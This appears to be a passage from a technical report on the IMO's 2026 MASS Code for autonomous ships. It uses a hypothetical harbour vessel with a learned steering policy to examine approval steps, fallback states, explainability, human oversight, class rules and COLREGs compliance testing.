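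Those rules long assumed a crew on board. In 2018, three IMO committees began checking how the rules would apply to autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). In the meantime, IMO had interim guidelines for trials and general guidelines for approving unusual designs. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, is the first set of common rules for these ships. It requires their software to be explainable, a requirement that UNECE's summary of the new road rules does not mention.

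### A voluntary code for cargo ships

The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but countries don't have to apply it, and most of its provisions use "should" where a binding rule would use "shall". It covers cargo ships under the first chapter of SOLAS, which broadly means ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, and only where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. According to *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026), IMO has put off the question of passenger ships until it has more experience.

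The Code does not cover the harbour vessel, which is too small and never leaves port. But IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable, and this example assumes that the vessel's flag state accepts.

The Code can apply to a ship with a full crew if software performs some of the crew's functions, although IMO (2026) announced it as a framework for vessels with little or no human crew. The four degrees of autonomy that Morgan attributes to the Code, from decision support to full autonomy, come from IMO's earlier work and do not appear in the adopted text. Instead, each ship has an official record that lists who or what performs each function in each phase of the voyage, who supervises it, and from where. The harbour vessel's record might assign steering to the policy in the channel and to an officer for the last 50 m. This would help a reviewer more than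 a single degree of autonomy, because it shows that the reviewer needs no evidence of how the policy handles docking.

An autonomous ship has to be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. The IMO does not specify an accident rate that meets this standard, so the applicant and the flag state must agree on the criteria. One criterion could be a limit of one collision per million kilometres.

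A ship approved by its flag state may face further requirements in other countries' waters, because IMO urges governments to facilitate the operation of ships that comply with the Code but lets them add safety measures within their own jurisdictions. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* questions how this fits with the law of the sea, since the Code came from a technical committee concerned with safety and navigation. If a ship changes flag, its certificate lapses and the new flag state has to satisfy itself that the ship complies.

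### Five steps to a certificate

IMO divides approval into five steps, which may overlap. For the harbour vessel, they might look like this.

| Step | Main documents | Harbour vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design | Concept of operations; outline risk assessment | The 2 km route, the wind limit and the ferry traffic |
| 2. Preliminary approval | Full risk assessment; division of tasks between people and software; test plan | Who takes over if AIS data freezes, and how testers will check this |
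| 3. Testing | Reports of tests and simulations | 10,000 simulated trips and the supervised trips in the harbour |
| 4. Final approval | Final design; summary of why the ship is as safe as a conventional one | The assurance case |
| 5. Operation | Revised documents if approved assumptions change | A new risk assessment when the ferry company buys a faster ferry |

The flag state then issues a MASS Safety Certificate after a survey, or has a recognised classification society issue it. A *remote operations centre*, from which people on shore control or supervise a ship, needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

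The test plan must cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing. For the harbour policy, testers could freeze the ferry's reported position, deliver two AIS reports in the wrong order, or make a lidar beam return its maximum range. The plan must also cover how the system reacts to faults and whether it reaches a safe state.

Unlike AMLAS-RL, the Code doesn't require a separate verification team or a test plan that the developers never see. The applicant writes the plan and submits it before testing, so the developers could train the policy on every scenario in it. A flag state can ask for other information, and it would be sensible to use that power to have the policy tested on some scenarios that the developers haven't seen.

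IMO recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale trials, but doesn't allow simulation to replace those trials. For a learned controller, full-scale trials are a useful check on the simulator but weak evidence of a low accident rate. If the harbour vessel completes 300 real trips without incident, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still 1% per trip. The builders would learn more by comparing the real trips with simulated ones, for example in stopping distance and in how closely the vessel passes the ferry.

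A ship can start work during these trials under a provisional certificate, which limits it to a stated area and period. Testers must add safeguards that the finished design may not have, such as an officer at the controls. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, some countries were unsure during negotiations on the Code whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue this certificate. The adopted text assigns this to the flag state.

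### Hazards and fallback states

The risk assessment has to cover *systemic* hazards as well as component failures. Systemic hazards can arise from a flaw in the system's structure or an unforeseen interaction between its parts. A policy that slows down in response to the 900 m mark rather than the ferry fits this description fairly well, since every component works as designed.

The Code also requires the applicant to consider foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once, and to rely mainly on independent layers of protection. If the policy and the limiter both rely on one lidar that fog can blind, the builders can hardly count the limiter as an independent layer. A reviewer could use this provision to ask for the observation evidence that the combined argument depends on.

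IMO uses "operational design domain" for a single system and "operational envelope" for the whole ship. Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is inside its own domain. The harbour policy can do this easily for wind, using an anemometer and a limit of 10 metres per second. Detecting traffic unlike anything in its training is much harder, and one of the specialists who tried SAFE-RL had assumed that some other component would do it.

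A system can leave its domain while the ship stays within its envelope. If AIS data freezes while a qualified officer is on the bridge, the officer can steer, and the ship is only in a *degraded state*. If nobody can take over, the ship must enter a *fallback state*, which its designers chose and assessed in advance.

A vessel's fallback response must avoid harm to other ships, and being in the fallback state must not create an intolerable risk. Stopping is the obvious fallback for many vessels, but a limiter that leaves the harbour vessel drifting across the ferry's route would not meet this requirement. The builders might need a second fallback, such as backing out of the route and anchoring. Road experts have postponed the question of a car that stops as planned in a dangerous place. The maritime text already covers this in principle, although a flag state still has to decide which risks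 are intolerable.

### Software that must be explainable

Under the IMO's Code for autonomous ships, software should be "transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life" in all its decision-making processes. The Code never mentions AI or machine learning, although MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* presents it as support for AI-enabled ships. One of the Code's principles is to be technology neutral, so the same provision applies to a PID controller and a neural network.

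Read strictly, the Code would require the harbour builders to explain why the policy chose each rudder angle. They might submit Shapley values or a surrogate model. But the Code includes no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the policy, so a chart that wrongly attributed a turn to the ferry could satisfy an official who did not ask for a follow-up test.

A looser reading of the requirement relies on its stated purpose, which is for the relevant people to understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and design documents. Under this reading, developers could submit the reward function, the list of observations, the training scenarios and the development log without any post-hoc explanation.

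The looser reading fits the stated purpose better, but it gives little weight to the words "all decision-making processes". Flag states may well disagree about which reading is right. Under either one, an official has good grounds to ask for the reward function, because it is part of how developers built the controller. People who would start with the reward therefore have a firmer basis in the MASS Code than in the published summaries of the road rules.

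Under the chapter on navigation, the system should also predict how the situation around the ship will develop and make its analysis accessible as necessary. This is difficult for a policy that goes straight from range readings to a rudder angle, because it may contain no prediction that anyone can read. The builders could add a tracking program that displays the ferry's expected path, but the policy might not use that path. The officer would then see a reasonable forecast that had no effect on the ship's next turn.

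The requirements for records are easier to meet. The ship must keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its operation and, where applicable, its automated decisions, and investigators can ask for this data. The harbour policy has about 46 inputs and two outputs. Recording these once a second for 30 days produces about 124 million numbers, or half a gigabyte at four bytes each. With the log and the exact version of the network, an investigator could rerun any decision, change the ferry's speed and see whether the policy would have acted differently. Raw lidar scans would take far more space, but investigators would need some of them to tell whether the sensor or the policy had missed the ferry.

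### The master and the remote operator

Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the master has overall responsibility at all times, even when not on the ship. The master must be a human and may work from a remote operations centre only if nobody is on board. Command can pass from one master to another during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time.

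The master must be able to intervene. Crew and remote operators must be able to interpret what the system reports, check its decisions and override it. The override must work immediately and be independent of the system.

Michael Kei, a vice president at ABS, thinks this reflects a wider change. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) writes that the industry's attention is moving from ships without people to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. ABS has a commercial interest in certifying such ships, but the Code similarly states that operating without any human interaction has limitations, and that people should be ready to take over autonomous functions at any time.

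An officer may have little time to intervene. Suppose a display first shows that the policy is ignoring a slow ferry when the harbour vessel is 300 m from the ferry's track and travelling at 3 metres per second. To stop 150 m short of the track, the vessel must reverse its thruster at least 198 m away. That gives the officer 34 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and act, and connection delays leave a remote operator with less. IMO requires "ample time and sufficient information" but doesn't specify how many seconds that means. The builders would have to measure how long officers take to respond to dangerous encounters they don't expect.

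One person may also supervise several vessels. If each of two vessels needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time, and their busy periods are independent, both will need it at once 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours in a year of continuous service. The overlap would probably be longer for vessels in the same harbour, since the same fog or evening traffic affects both. The Code gives adding a second ship to a remote operations centre as an example of a change that may require the approval to be reviewed.

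### Class rules and advice on AI

Classification societies publish rules, which a shipowner must follow to keep a ship in class, and non-binding advice. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) sets minimum requirements that its members write into their own rules. Its members include DNV, ABS, ClassNK, Bureau Veritas and Lloyd's Register.

The IMO's MASS Code refers to three of the IACS unified requirements. E22 covers computer-based systems, while E26 and E27 cover the cyber resilience of ships and of their onboard equipment, respectively. E22 grades a system by how dangerous its failure could be, so a controller that steers the ship would need much more scrutiny than one that controls the cabin lights. The Code lists E22 among the standards that applicants may use to show the quality of their software.

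DNV's recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) offers a framework for building confidence that a system meets expectations by learning more about its properties and behaviour. It applies to AI in general, and DNV intends it to cover a system's whole life. A shipowner can keep class without following it unless a contract or an approver requires it.

Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* also lists "explicability" among the ethical principles behind the practice, along with beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. This principle gives the harbour builders a reason to offer explanations, but no way to tell whether an attribution chart is accurate.

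Hafver (2025) explains why DNV treats AI as a special case and how it would respond. DNV would use an approach based on risk and uncertainty to address gaps in knowledge, and modularity to address divided responsibilities. Modularity could help where one company trains the policy, another supplies the lidar and a shipyard installs both. Each could provide the evidence for its own part if someone checks the assumptions it makes about the others' parts. For example, a supplier's claim that its lidar detects buoys at 200 m may not hold if the shipyard mounts the lidar behind a crane.

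DNV's conventional certificates usually last three to five years, but it warns that each new data point could invalidate the certificate of an AI-enabled system. This is true of a controller that keeps learning in service, because its behaviour could change after every trip. It is an exaggeration for a frozen policy, whose weights don't change as it collects data. A frozen policy can still become less safe as its surroundings change, but this happens more slowly.

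DNV argued in 2026 for continuous assurance, with real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. Monitoring a frozen policy might show that ferries had started crossing faster than any in its training. If the builders retrain the controller, the updated evidence would include new test results.

The MASS Code is less clear about retraining. Its certificates follow the SOLAS cycle of up to five years, with surveys at least once a year. If the harbour builders retrained every month, a five-year certificate would cover 60 policies, and the initial and annual surveys would coincide with only five of them. A major modification, such as a software update that may affect "compatibility, security and stability", requires an extra survey. But a retrained policy can keep the same inputs, outputs and file size and still respond differently to a ferry, so a builder could argue that compatibility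 and security were unaffected.

Other provisions favour a fresh review. IMO expects software to be tested throughout its life and the concept of operations to be re-evaluated after software changes. The safest course for the builders is to agree at the start that every retrained policy must repeat a fixed set of tests, and take some new ones, before it steers the vessel. They could also agree which changes in the results would require the surveyor to return.

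### Testing compliance with the COLREGs

The Code requires an autonomous navigation system to be able to act in accordance with the COLREGs. Its decisions should be timely, based on an assessment of risk, and within safe operating limits. The system should not avoid one collision by creating another intolerable risk. IMO does not set a score or pass mark for any of these criteria.

The COLREGs don't provide one either, because they were written for seafarers. An action to avoid a collision must be taken in ample time and with due regard for good seamanship, and a change of course must be large enough for the other vessel to notice. Engineers who put these duties into a reward and testers who score compliance automatically both have to choose numbers for them.

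A simple program could score each crossing encounter by recording how long before the closest approach the vessel began to act, how much it turned or slowed, and whether it passed behind the other ship. The falsification study of ship motion planning used more formal rules of this kind to search for violations. The score depends heavily on the thresholds, even for a hypothetical policy that meets 1,000 ferries and always passes behind them.

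| Meaning of "ample time" | Encounters that pass |
|---|---|
| At least 30 seconds before the closest approach | 990 |
| At least 60 seconds | 910 |
| At least 90 seconds | 620 |

The same controller is either 99% or 62% compliant, depending on a number that the IMO has not set. A builder who reports only the percentage leaves out that number, which a captain would want to argue about.

Experienced officers do not always follow the rules literally. Three of the four officers who tried the contrastive explanations wanted to break a COLREGs rule in one encounter, and an automatic scorer would have given them a lower score for it. The COLREGs permit a departure from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, so a tester has to decide whether the danger was immediate and the departure necessary.

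A vessel's duties can also conflict when it meets several others at once. Suppose the ferry crosses from the harbour vessel's right while a motor launch crosses from its left. The harbour vessel must give way to the ferry but hold its course and speed for the launch. It cannot do both, so a program that scores each pair of vessels separately will record a violation whatever the policy does. A sensible officer would slow down early and make the intention obvious to the launch.

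Testers can't cover these combinations one by one. If another vessel can have any of four relations to the harbour vessel (crossing from the right, meeting head-on, being overtaken, or having to give way), three other vessels make 64 arrangements when the order of their distances matters. Giving each of the three ten possible speeds raises the total to 64,000, which still excludes variations in the wind and in the distances themselves.

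A practical compromise is to let a program score every simulated encounter and have experienced officers judge a sample. The sample should include the low-scoring encounters and a random selection of those that passed, because otherwise nobody would find the faults that the program can't detect. Suppose officers judge 200 encounters and find 20 unacceptable. If the program passes six of those 20 and matches the officers' judgements on the rest, its overall agreement is 97%, but it misses 30% of the bad encounters, which is the figure the safety case should report.

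### A certified navigation system

HiNAS Control, the Avikus collision-avoidance system, received DNV type approval in April 2026, putting it further along the approval process than most such systems. Type approval covers a product that many ships can install, whereas approval under the MASS Code covers the whole ship, and evidence about individual systems forms part of the testing step. A shipowner could submit the HiNAS approval at that step but would still have to show that the sensors, crew and fallback states work together on that ship.

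Most ships with HiNAS may never need a MASS certificate. IMO specifies that enhanced automation doesn't by itself make a conventional ship autonomous, and Avikus requires a certified officer on the bridge at all times. A flag state could reasonably decide that the existing rules are enough.

The approval is also weak evidence about learned control, because it is unclear from the announcement whether the system uses any. The type approval is no precedent for the harbour policy if written rules choose the manoeuvres. If a trained policy chooses them, its reward, observations and tests would greatly interest others seeking approval for one. A flag state that received the type approval as evidence could find out which is the case by asking for the test reports behind it.

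According to the IMO, Japan ran trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres in the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project to prepare for commercial use. Regulators could learn from such trials how often people take over and why, which they can't learn from a product certificate.

### The timetable to 2032

Before IMO makes a compulsory Code, it plans an *experience-building phase* in which countries and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. In May, its working group ran out of time to design this phase. The next chance is the committee's session of 14–18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*, 2026).

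The group's draft instructions for December include a reporting template and specifications for a shared data store. For learned controllers, the most useful entries would be the hours in service, the number of takeovers by people or limiters, the number of fallback states and the policy version. Without the version, nobody could tell whether a fall in takeovers came from better training or calmer weather. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry group One Sea wants standardised data collection.

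MarineLink reports that work on the mandatory Code is due to start in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations told the committee in May that these dates were unrealistic and suggested that the Code enter into force in 2036. IMO kept the 2030 adoption target but accepted that it might have to change. Until a mandatory code takes effect, each flag state can decide for itself how much explanation a learned controller needs.
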